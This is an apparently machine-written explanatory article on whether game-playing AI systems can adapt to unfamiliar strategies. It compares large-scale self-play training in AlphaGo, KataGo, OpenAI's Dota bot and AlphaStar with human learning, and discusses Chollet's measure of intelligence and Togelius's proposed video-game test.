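# Can AI systems adapt to strategies they have never met? Large-scale training compared with human learning from few games

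## Training, play and what counts as a novel strategy

The best chess and Go programs now beat every human player. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Such programs owe their strength to far more practice than any person could get. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020). A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

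Most adults can learn a new board game in an evening, and a player who loses twice to the same trick will usually try something else the third time. Whether AI systems can also do this, and cope with a strategy they have never met, is a separate question from how strong they are. The answer depends on when a system learns and what is new to it.

### How a Go program learns and plays

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and stones that the opponent completely encloses are removed. A typical turn offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can work through every continuation. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used neural networks to narrow the search. A neural network is in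 effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights to improve the output. Given a position, AlphaGo's policy network assigns each legal move a probability, and its value network estimates who will win.

The policy network started with imitation learning, in which a system learns to predict the moves people made in recorded games. DeepMind's team trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, adjusting the weights to make the human's move more probable. On positions held back from training, the network picked the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier attempt. This stage doesn't reward winning, so a network trained this way reproduces what people tend to do, including their bad habits.

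The next stage was self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. A copy of the imitation network played repeatedly against its own earlier versions, chosen at random because a network that practises only against its latest version can become good at beating that one player and little else. The team adjusted the network's weights to make the moves it had played slightly more probable after a win and slightly less probable after a loss. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the original imitation network.

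Variety in the practice games also mattered for the value network. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised their outcomes, and its error on unseen positions was about twice its error on the training positions (0.37 against 0.19). The team then generated 30 million new positions, each from a different self-play game, which nearly eliminated the gap.

Once a match begins, AlphaGo adds search. Before each move it runs a large number of simulations, each of which steps forward from the current position through possible moves and replies. At every step the simulation follows the move *a* with the highest value of

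$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that went through that move in position *s*, *P* is the probability that the policy network gave the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo combines the value network's score for that position with the result of a quick simulated game played from there to the end, then uses the combined score to update the averages. AlphaGo then plays the move it has tried most often. Go programmers measure search effort in visits, the number of positions a program examines before each move.

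The formula affects unfamiliar play because a move with a tiny *P* gets a tiny bonus, so the search seldom looks at it, however good it may be. Silver and colleagues noticed that the imitation network guided the search better than the stronger self-play network did. They guessed that this was because people consider a wider spread of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one.

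AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), it learns by reinforcement alone, from wins and losses. It begins with an untrained network. Search finds slightly better moves than the network would choose alone, training pushes the network towards those moves, and the improved network makes the next round of search better. KataGo, an open-source program that researchers have studied closely for weaknesses, uses the same loop. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that it went from random play to a level above ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program from Facebook, in 19 days and 4.2 million games. Volunteers have continued the training since November 2020, adding more than 106 million games, according to KataGo's training site.

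### Learning in training and learning during play

All the learning described so far happens before the match. Plaat separates a training phase, in which games change the network's weights, from a usage phase, in which the finished network only guides the search. In the usage phase the program has a frozen policy, meaning that its way of choosing moves doesn't change, whatever its opponent does. Released game programs usually run this way, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) assumes a frozen policy in looking for ways to beat one.

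A frozen policy can still respond to situations it has never met. Go games regularly reach positions that nobody has played before, and AlphaGo handles them by calculating afresh each time. But it can meet an unfamiliar strategy well only if its training included something similar enough for the networks to evaluate the position correctly, or if the search goes far enough ahead to find the danger. The search also depends on the networks, which determine which moves it explores. If both fail, the program loses, and it is liable to lose in the same way the next day, because the defeat doesn't change its weights. Its developers can add the lost games to the training data and train it again, but then the adaptation comes from the developers and the new training run, and it may take a great many games.

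People can change how they play from one game to the next. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Othello, where a move flips the opponent's discs to one's own colour. Beginners like to flip as many discs as possible. After some games they learn that this tends to leave them short of moves later and opens good squares to the opponent, and they begin to read the same board differently. The paper distinguishes this competence, built up over repeated games, from the ability to reason well within a single game. A frozen Go program reasons very well within a game, but it no longer learns from one game to the next once training is over.

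Language models' weights are also usually frozen during use, but their behaviour can change within a session because everything that has happened in the session is part of the input from which they produce the next move. This is called in-context learning. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) relies on it. Models with fixed parameters play many rounds of a game in which each side chooses to cooperate or defect, and they revise a written plan every five rounds. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) describes a more direct method, giving a model its own past games as examples.

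So a system with fixed weights may still be able to adapt, provided a record of the opponent's play reaches the part of the system that picks the move. AlphaGo's networks receive the current board and some recent moves, but nothing from earlier games. A language model can receive all of those games as text, though it may not use them well. The people whom Guo and colleagues observed shifted fairly steadily from greedy moves to far-sighted ones, while language agents built to learn from experience made noisy gains that often did not last.

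### What "novel" can mean

A strategy is new to a system if it is absent, or nearly absent, from the games the system trained on, even though the rules are the same. Machine-learning researchers call such a strategy out-of-distribution. The term applies whether or not people know the strategy. A Go program that has only played itself may never have seen a clumsy plan that Go teachers see often, and it may know well a line of play that would astonish a professional.

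The rules can also change while the game stays recognisable, and KataGo's developers have tried many such variants. During training, Wu randomly varied the board size and several rules, such as whether players may make moves that capture their own stones. KataGo is therefore used to such changes, which might well trouble a program trained on one board under one set of rules. But on boards far outside the trained range, with sides of thirty-odd lines, the official networks "start to behave nonsensically", according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page. A version that a volunteer spent months retraining for large boards wins virtually every game against them. Less extreme changes do less damage. One experimental network was trained on boards of up to 15 by 15 and had not been trained on the full-sized board. KataGo's developers expected it to be weak there compared with other programs, but possibly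 still very strong by the standards of human amateurs. Retraining can also make a network worse on other boards, as happened with a version specialised for the small 9 by 9 board, which can no longer judge other sizes accurately.

A game can also be entirely new to the player, who then has to work out what the moves do and perhaps even what counts as winning. A Go network cannot play such a game because its inputs and outputs are points on a Go board. A language model can read a description of the game and try to play. People already know a lot about objects, turn-taking and scoring, so it is hard to tell how much they learned from the first few games.

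Evidence about one of these situations is a poor guide to the others. A program might cope with almost any new strategy in Go and still be useless at everything else. A model that learns unfamiliar games quickly might still fall for the same trap ten times in a game it has already learned.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

In a known game, a fixed policy can in principle do well without adapting. For example, in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins whatever the other loses, an equilibrium strategy is one that no opponent can beat on average, however strange their play. A strategy's exploitability measures how far it falls short of that ideal, as the amount the best possible counter-strategy wins against it beyond the value of the game. The value is what each side would get if both played perfectly, which is zero in a symmetric game like rock-paper-scissors.

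Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and an opponent plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. A player who always plays paper wins 60% of the rounds and loses 20%, for an average gain of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per round, or about 400 points over a thousand rounds. Always playing rock yields 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and always playing scissors yields 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The uniform random player, who chooses each move a third of the time, gets the average of these three results, which is zero.

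Playing rock-paper-scissors at random gains nothing on average, even against a weak opponent, but no opponent can beat it on average either. Someone who always plays paper can be beaten every round by an opponent who notices and switches to scissors. A compromise is to play paper outright in half the rounds and choose at random in the rest, which means playing paper two-thirds of the time and rock and scissors a sixth each. This halves both the average gain from always playing paper and the average loss if the opponent switches to scissors.

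| Player | Average gain per round against the 60% rock player | Exploitability per round |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0 | 0 |
| Half paper, half random | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Always paper | 0.4 | 1 |

The trade-off in the table applies to players who fix their proportions in advance. A player who watches the opponent can exploit them until they adapt, then return to safer play, though the opponent may be watching too. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) uses a simple bot that counts how often a player follows each of three habits: repeating the previous choice, switching to the choice that would have beaten it, and switching to the choice it would have beaten. The bot then plays to beat the most common habit, so the more a player relies on one habit, the easier that player is to predict.

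In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) collected 43 bots from old programming competitions and had them play matches of a thousand rounds. The best, a hand-written program called Greenberg, gained 288 points per match on average, and the bot that did best against it took fewer than four. Greenberg's code was fixed, but it kept a history of the opponent's moves. The low figure for its losses covers only opponents in the collection, so it may understate Greenberg's weakness. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents against each bot separately, they usually found larger losses.

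Language models can do something similar within a session. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models won more often than people did in 300-round matches against bots with detectable patterns.

An equilibrium strategy is safe against new strategies but is not designed to exploit them. Its guarantee no longer holds once the rules change, and it does not extend to games with several players or with partners. In Go, nobody knows what the equilibrium strategy is, and the game's roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions are far too many to compute a program's exploitability exactly. Researchers can instead train an opponent solely to beat a given program, and whatever that opponent wins is a lower limit on the program's exploitability. If the attack fails, a better one may still exist.

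### Why self-play can miss the equilibrium

In self-play, the next version of a program can attack any weakness in the current one, so the method seems a natural route to an unbeatable strategy. Mathematicians have proved that idealised forms of self-play converge on an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In the classic version, each player endlessly repeats the process of finding an exact best reply to the average of the other's past play. Real programs don't meet these conditions, because they train for a limited time, find only approximate replies and represent what they have learned in a network of limited size.

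Simple self-play, in which each version trains to beat the one before, also assumes that a version that beats the latest one will beat all the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this is false in some games. Suppose the first version of a rock-paper-scissors program always plays rock. The second learns to play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor, but the fourth plays the same way as the first and loses to the second.

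Games with such circles, where A beats B and B beats C but C beats A, are called non-transitive. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies, each beating the next and the last beating the first. Most of these would be odd, weak strategies that no one would choose to play. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that cycles are most common at middling levels of skill and become rare towards the top, hence the spinning top in the title. They also show that training against a varied population of opponents helps because a new version that must beat many earlier ones is less likely to go in circles.

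*JiangJun* (2023) gives some support for the proposed shape. It examined more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and the self-play of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. It found cycles in both, with fewer among the strongest and weakest players. If this pattern held everywhere, a program far above human level would rarely lose to an odd strategy that weaker players can beat. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a counterexample in Go. They trained a program that beat KataGo at superhuman settings but lost to human amateurs.

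## The argument from data, and the replies to it

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned a strategy that Wang, Gleave and colleagues had discovered and used it to beat the top Go program KataGo in 14 games out of 15. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning (the training of large neural networks), wrote afterwards in *David beats Go-liath* that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo understood the game or relied on a mass of data "without true depth", and how it would cope with odd styles of play outside its training.

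Several researchers have put the argument behind this doubt in different ways. Step by step, it runs:

1. Given enough practice games or human records, a system can reach almost any level of skill at a game.
2. Skill gained this way is reliable only in situations like those in the data.
3. People become competent from little data, and they quickly revise how they play when it stops working.
4. Therefore a system's high skill after massive training is not evidence that it can adapt as people do.

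The argument from data holds only that a championship doesn't settle whether a program can adapt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adaptable learner has a 95% chance of reaching champion level after five million games, and an unadaptable one has a 90% chance. If the two kinds of learner are equally likely at the start, reaching champion level raises the probability that a learner is adaptable from 50% to about 51%. If each learner instead plays only ten games, and the chances of playing decently are 30% and 0.3%, then a learner that plays decently has a 99% probability of being adaptable.

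The strength of the argument depends on what counts as "like those in the data". A network can certainly handle more than the exact positions it has seen, as AlphaGo did. So the argument has to be that performance declines as situations become less like the training data. People disagree about how quickly it declines and whether anything other than more data can prevent the decline.

### Patterns and models

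Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, give a reason to expect a steep fall. They contrast two ways of learning. Pattern recognition means finding features that go with the right label or a high score across many examples. Model-building means working out what things exist and how they affect each other, then using that knowledge to explain, imagine and plan. They think people learn mainly by building models, and that the game-playing networks of the time mostly recognised patterns.

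Handwriting is one of their two test cases. The standard collection of handwritten digits has 6,000 training images of each digit, and the best networks misread only 0.2% of new ones, which is close to human accuracy. But after seeing a single example of an unfamiliar character, a person can recognise it in someone else's handwriting, break it into strokes and invent other characters in the same style.

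The other case is Frostbite, an Atari game about hopping between ice floes to build an igloo. A DeepMind network practised it for 924 hours, and a professional tester practised for two. Lake and colleagues imagine changing the goal so that the player must get the lowest possible score, beat a friend only narrowly, or touch every floe exactly once. A person who knows what the floes and the bears do can try any of these goals straight away. The network has learned which moves lead to high scores on each screen, so it would need substantial retraining.

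Likewise, a player who sees why an opponent's trick works can look for a move that prevents it, but one who has only learned which positions tend to win may have to lose a great many games before playing differently.

Some of this is now out of date, because a language model can be given a new goal in one sentence of its instructions, although playing well towards that goal is harder. Lake and colleagues were criticising the networks of their day, and already thought later ones might learn to find new models of the world for themselves.

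### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, turned the complaint into a definition. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that developers can "buy" skill, either with unlimited training data or by building the necessary knowledge into the system, and that skill they have bought hides how well the system generalises. ARC Prize, the foundation behind Chollet's puzzle benchmarks, quotes his alternative, in which intelligence is "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Chollet's formula is long, but a simplified version looks like this:

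$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\left[\text{skill} \times \frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

*P* is prior knowledge, the share of the knowledge needed for a good solution that the learner has at the start. *E* is experience, the relevant new information the learner receives while learning, so it isn't simply the number of games.

*GD*, the generalisation difficulty, measures how far the best solution to the training situations falls short of what the test requires. It is zero if that solution also works perfectly in the test, and close to one if hardly anything carries over. So a program that has practised every position in noughts and crosses scores zero for playing the game perfectly. The full formula also gives some tasks more weight and averages over different courses of training.

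For example, two learners might end up equally good at a new card game, with a skill of 1, a generalisation difficulty of 0.4 and prior knowledge of 0.1. If one needed 0.7 units of experience and the other only 0.1, the quicker learner would score four times as high. But if the quicker learner had in fact spent years on similar card games, so that its true prior knowledge was 0.7, the two would score the same.

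| Learner | Prior knowledge | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 |
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 |
| Quick learner with years of similar games | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 |

Much of the debate over human and machine learning is about which of the last two rows describes people. Nobody can settle it by calculation, because Chollet defines these quantities by the length of the shortest possible program for a task, which no general method can compute. His ARC-AGI benchmarks are a practical substitute, made up of puzzles that people find easy and that are meant to resist memorisation and brute-force search.

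Chollet also ranks systems by how widely they generalise. The lowest rank is for programs that don't generalise at all, such as one that looks up the right move in a complete table. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a familiar kind, as an image classifier does with a new photograph of a cat. Broad generalisation means handling a whole field of activity, including situations the system's makers did not foresee. Chollet's example is a household robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the learner has met, and when he wrote, only living things had shown it. He insists on asking what the developers knew as well as what the system had seen, since a programmer who anticipates a problem can put the answer in by hand.

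On this scale, a Go program that handles a new position from ordinary play shows local generalisation. A bizarre strategy tests the limits of that ability, and learning an unknown game without instructions is closer to extreme generalisation.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's definition may tie general intelligence so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the benchmark measures only aptitude for those puzzles. Researchers also use the word "efficiency" for different things. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and takes this as support for Chollet. But that figure comes from comparing cost with performance, and a system can be cheap to run because its developers trained it for longer beforehand. Chollet wanted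 to stop people from mistaking the benefits of such training for intelligence.

### Togelius's hundred games

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues restated the argument in 2026 using video games as evidence. According to *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, they find a different weakness in each main approach. Systems that learn by trial and error master the exact scenarios they practised but can fail when colours or screen positions change. Planning programs depend less on earlier training but need a fast, accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models learn from text, and their training data includes few sequences of game states and actions. When they do play well, it is often because engineers have added software written for that particular game.

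Togelius and colleagues therefore propose a test in which a system must be able to play any of the top 100 games on Steam, a large online store for computer games, or on Apple's App Store, without having trained on them. It would get only as much playing time as a person would need, perhaps tens of hours per game. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that they describe the field as "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting" this. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) had proposed a test that is harsher in one respect, because agents must adapt when the rules change in the middle of play, with no warning and no earlier data.

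Nobody seems to have run Togelius's test in full, and there are practical obstacles. The games are under copyright, they run on different systems, and many move too fast for a model that takes seconds to choose an action. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) came closest. Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman worked on it, and had also worked with Lake on the paper about learning and thinking like people.

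The researchers began with 7,500 games from the two stores and picked 100 that were popular, highly rated and playable within a few minutes. A language model then wrote a simplified version of each, and human testers helped correct it. Other participants rated how similar the remakes' mechanics were to the originals, giving an average of 85.6 out of 100, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games.

Each of 106 people played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, also got two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while the model chose its next actions. Each model received a description of the game and recent screenshots, and could keep notes. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, although the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people did.

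That percentage is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. If the median person scores 100 on every game, a model that scored 1 on 35 games and 25 on the other 65 would have a geometric mean of about 8 but an ordinary average of almost 17. The actual results were roughly similar. The models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games and scored between 10% and 30% of the human level on most of the others. They occasionally beat the median person at easy games where a simple, quickly executed strategy was enough. They had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves.

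These results support Togelius's view of the models of early 2026, though the leading companies have since replaced theirs. They provide less evidence about learning over time. Two minutes is long enough to get the idea of a casual game. Togelius is thinking of tens of hours, enough for a player to fail, think about it and come back with a better plan. Ying and colleagues did not let anyone return to a game.

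*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a project that includes Togelius, adapted an older collection of arcade-style games for language models. It uses a language in which researchers can quickly write new games and levels. In NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius summarized how the models did: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them."

Programming is the obvious counterexample, since AI systems write excellent code for problems that nobody has set before. Togelius and colleagues answer that programming is a kind of game, with clear rules and quick feedback from testing, and that models have trained on it extensively. That may well be right, but the argument becomes untestable if critics infer from every success that the data covered the task and from every failure that it didn't. To avoid this, critics have to say in advance which tasks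 the data covers. Togelius does this in his test by naming the games and ruling out training on them.

### The head start that people bring

The test also favours people by design. Popular Science reports that Togelius and colleagues accept that good games are "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense". Someone who picks up a new game already knows that keys open doors and that unsupported objects fall, so it may be unfair to count only the hours spent on the game itself.

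Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, gave this reply a biological basis in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). A colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider is born ready to hunt, so neither can have learned its skill from experience. Zador argues that evolution has encoded much of the wiring for such behaviour in the genome. On this view, a newborn animal starts with the results of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, unlike an untrained network, whose weights are random.

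People also learn for years before they meet any particular game. A thirty-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 175,000 hours, some 190 times as long as DeepMind's network spent on Frostbite. If all of that time counts as practice, the human has had far more training than the network.

Lake and colleagues heard this objection from a reviewer and agreed with it. They replied that people never start from scratch, and "that is the secret to their success". The question for them is what form this prior knowledge takes and how people apply it so quickly to something new. They emphasise two kinds of knowledge that appear early in life. Infants expect objects to persist and stay in one piece, and they understand that other people have goals. A child who watches someone play can therefore guess which objects are good and which are dangerous before touching the controls.

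There is a limit to how much evolution can explain. Zador himself points out that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one. It can hold rules for building a brain, including one that learns well, but it can hardly hold the openings of Go or the way to beat a particular video game. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlphaGo paper and co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that evolution may well have prepared people for seeing and moving, but that mathematics and programming are too recent for that. If people still learn them quickly and reliably, they may have a better way of learning.

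Sutskever also said that today's models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique. Most people would expect a second student, who does nearly as well after 100 hours, to have the better career. He blamed much of the problem on training models too narrowly for the tests that companies use to compare them. In *Research Statement*, Sam Earle, who studies game-playing agents at New York University, also doubts that large models trained on static data will become generally capable, because they have had too little contact with environments in which they can act.

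Whether the comparison is fair matters a great deal for judging whether brains use a better learning algorithm than computers do, but much less for predicting whether a given program will recover from a new trick. A person who adapts by drawing on thirty years of life has still adapted. That head start explains why people adapt quickly, but it gives no reason to expect a Go program without one to do the same.

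### Pretraining as a cost paid once

If knowledge makes people fast learners, developers can try to give machines knowledge too. They hope that broad pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge variety of text, images or tasks, will prepare it for new tasks as childhood prepares people. Pretraining takes a lot of experience, but it only has to be done once. If it took the equivalent of a million hours of experience, and the model then learned ten million new tasks for its users, the share per task would be six minutes. A program that only plays Go cannot spread its training over many tasks in this way.

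Researchers who study meta-learning, or learning to learn, have shown that slow training can produce fast learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, showed that a large language model could pick up many tasks by in-context learning from a few examples. DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) applied the idea to an agent trained on a vast range of small tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent improved at new tasks from the same kind of world over a few attempts, about as quickly as people did.

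Both results count against the claim that massive training produces only fixed habits. They don't show how far this ability to adapt extends, because the agent's new tasks took place in a world much like the one it had trained in. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, unveiled in 2025, adds the reasoning of the company's Gemini language models to an agent for 3D games. Popular Science reports that the company calls it a significant step towards playing games outside its training.

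*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives a language model the written rules of a game and some records of play. The model then writes a program that simulates the game, including the legal moves and the conditions for ending it. A conventional search program uses the simulation to look ahead and choose moves. For games with hidden information, the model also writes code that estimates what the player cannot see.

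This partly answers Togelius. If programming is the one game that AI has mastered, a system can turn an unfamiliar game into a programming problem. The approach also resembles what Lake and colleagues asked for, since the system builds an explicit model of the game and plans with it. But it needs written rules and a game simple enough to simulate quickly. It therefore can't handle modern action games, which meet neither condition, or games whose rules the player has to discover.

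Chollet's formula penalizes pretraining less than one might expect, because it counts only knowledge relevant to the new task. If experience is measured only after pretraining, whatever the model already knows about the task counts as prior knowledge (*P*) instead, and the denominator stays the same. A model trained on trillions of words, hardly any of them relevant to the new game, starts with a small *P* and deserves a high score if it then learns fast, whereas a model trained on a complete guide to the game deserves a low one. A developer who doesn't know what was in the training data can't tell these two cases apart.

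### Players who may not need to adapt

Another reply is that adaptation may not be necessary. If self-play brings a program close enough to equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, the program will miss some easy wins against weak players because it can't learn during a match, but no opponent will be able to exploit it much.

A recent system for Generals.io makes the reply look plausible. In this online game, players spread their armies over a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a fixed version of the program won 946 of 1,147 games against the site's players. It also won 189 of 256 games against the player the community regards as the best ever, who had plenty of time over those games to look for a weakness.

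A player at equilibrium in a symmetric game should lose no more than half its games in the long run, and this program lost about a quarter of these. The record is therefore consistent with near-equilibrium play, but it is equally consistent with a large weakness that nobody has found yet, as KataGo once had. The reply holds in principle, but applying it to a particular program requires evidence from opponents who have tried hard to exploit that program. Even a perfect equilibrium player would fail Togelius's test, since its strategy applies to only one game.

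### What each side should expect to see

A program that beats a champion after millions of games is no surprise to either side. The two sides part ways over other observations.

| Observation | Expected if data buys only narrow skill | Expected if the replies are right |
|---|---|---|
| Experts train opponents to beat a superhuman program | A plan that weak players could stop wins repeatedly | Even the best attackers win no more than half their games |
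| People play games whose objects look and behave strangely | They still learn much faster than machines | They slow down towards the speed of machines |
| Developers pretrain successive models on more data | Scores rise on known games and barely move on new ones | Each generation needs fewer attempts at a new game |
| A model plays the same opponent many times | It keeps falling for the same trick | It finds an answer and goes on using it |

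The observation about strange objects tests the reply from prior knowledge and also affects the case for pretraining. If people learn quickly mainly because they know so much, then machines that know a lot should learn quickly too. If those machines don't, either they have the wrong kind of knowledge or people have something besides knowledge. The models in AI GameStore had read far more than any of the 106 people they played against, but still did much worse in the first two minutes of a new game.

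## What public matches and ladders showed

When a game program plays in public, people can try any strategy against it, including ones that never came up in its training. People did this long before programs used neural networks.

### Chess, and one game of Go

In the 1990s, chess programs searched a limited number of moves ahead and then estimated which side stood better. Strong players exploited this with anti-computer tactics. They built up small advantages so slowly that the danger lay beyond the last move the program examined. They also kept the position complicated, because a program can't search as far ahead when there are more possible moves.

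Trying to confuse computers with unusual moves often failed. In his 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov opened with such moves, hoping the computer would play badly without its opening book, a stored collection of recommended first moves. The plan backfired and Kasparov lost the match. He said afterwards that the strange openings hadn't suited his style.

Programs like AlphaGo are better at slow manoeuvring, but they search selectively and can miss a single decisive move. Lee Sedol found one in the fourth game of their match, on 13 March 2016, after losing the first three. At move 78 he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the middle of the board. According to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, AlphaGo had put the chance of a person playing there at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo does very little search on moves it rates as that unlikely. It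 replied with a mistake but still estimated its chance of winning at 70%, and that estimate didn't collapse until about move 87.

Lee had won with White, but he asked to play Black in the last game because he thought a win with Black would be worth more. He lost that game. Five games are too few to tell whether he had found a weakness he could have exploited again or had played one excellent move in one position.

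### The first Dota bot

OpenAI gave people many more attempts. In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one character (a hero), while streams of weak computer-controlled soldiers (creeps) march towards the enemy. OpenAI's first bot learned a one-on-one version, mostly by self-play. In August 2017 it beat several leading professionals, and one of them, Sumail, called it unbeatable.

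OpenAI then set the bot up at The International, a major Dota tournament, and let players try to beat it by any means, over more than 1,000 games. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes the methods that worked. Some players got the creeps to chase them around the map, dozens at a time, until the bot's tower fell. Others bought two items that made them faster than the bot at the start, killed it early and used that advantage to kill it again. A few very good players hit it with several spells in quick succession.

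The last method is just skilful play, but leading a line of creeps around the map is close to a pure out-of-distribution strategy. It works because the bot never learned how to respond.

OpenAI repaired one weakness during the tournament week. On Monday, a professional player, Pajkatt, had won a game by buying a healing item, the magic wand, unusually early. The team added that purchase to the list the bot could practise with, and the bot learned to handle it through more self-play. OpenAI expected to fix the other exploits in a similar way. But somebody had to notice Pajkatt's trick before the bot could practise against it, and the full game would need a system able to handle "totally weird and wacky situations it's never seen".

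### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build a base and an army, and try to destroy the opponent's buildings, while much of the map stays hidden. Each player chooses one of three races with different units. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced a program that had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each by five games to none, in December 2018.

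AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games. DeepMind then ran a 14-day league in which many versions of the program, called agents, played each other and new agents kept joining. Each agent accumulated up to 200 years of play.

The two 5–0 scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Each professional faced a different agent from DeepMind's league in every game, so whatever MaNa learned about his opponent in game three might not apply in game four. The agents could also see every visible unit on the map at once, while a person has to move a camera to see them all. Scientific American reported that critics called the matches unfair.

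On 24 January 2019, MaNa played a live exhibition game against a new AlphaStar prototype that had to move the camera to see different parts of the map. He repeatedly flew a transport ship carrying a few soldiers to the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar turned its army round to respond, and the transport escaped. Meanwhile, MaNa built Immortals, which are strong against the Stalkers that AlphaStar had massed, and won. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* calls AlphaStar's handling of its units a blatant failure.

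AlphaStar's reaction might have been reasonable the first time, but it became a weakness because MaNa could count on it. He noticed the pattern within a single game and built a plan around it, though he had already played five games against related agents. AlphaStar's network has a memory that lasts through a game, so information about the earlier times was available to it, but training hadn't taught it to respond differently. Still, this was one game against a prototype that had trained for only seven days. DeepMind rated the camera version almost as strong as the one that saw everything, but its internal scale was based on games between agents, so it couldn't measure how an agent would cope with a trick that no other agent plays.

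### A league designed to find its own weaknesses

DeepMind paid much more attention to such tricks when training a new version. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a program exploring at random is very unlikely to find a whole new strategy, because it would need to take the right actions over thousands of steps. They therefore started every agent from a network that had learned to imitate 971,000 human games, and penalised it during later training for drifting too far from human play.

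The league had main agents, which DeepMind intended to release against people, and exploiters, which existed to find weaknesses. Some exploiters trained against the current main agents only, while others looked for strategies that beat the whole league. The main agents played about a third of their games as ordinary self-play. In most of the rest they met past members of the league, with the hardest opponents coming up most often. If *w* is an agent's chance of beating an opponent, the league picks that opponent with probability

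$$P(\text{opponent}) \propto (1-w)^p$$

where *p* sets how strongly the league favours hard opponents. With *p* = 2, for example, an opponent that the agent beats half the time turns up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. A rare trick that works therefore gets a lot of practice, whereas in a league that chose opponents evenly the agent could almost ignore it. Over 44 days the league created nearly 900 players.

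This means fewer strategies are new to the program by the time it plays people. Training also transferred somewhat to a separate set of agents that Vinyals and colleagues kept, which followed 17 hand-picked strategies, including early attacks with flying units. The main agents got better against them as training went on. None of this lets AlphaStar learn about an opponent from one match to the next.

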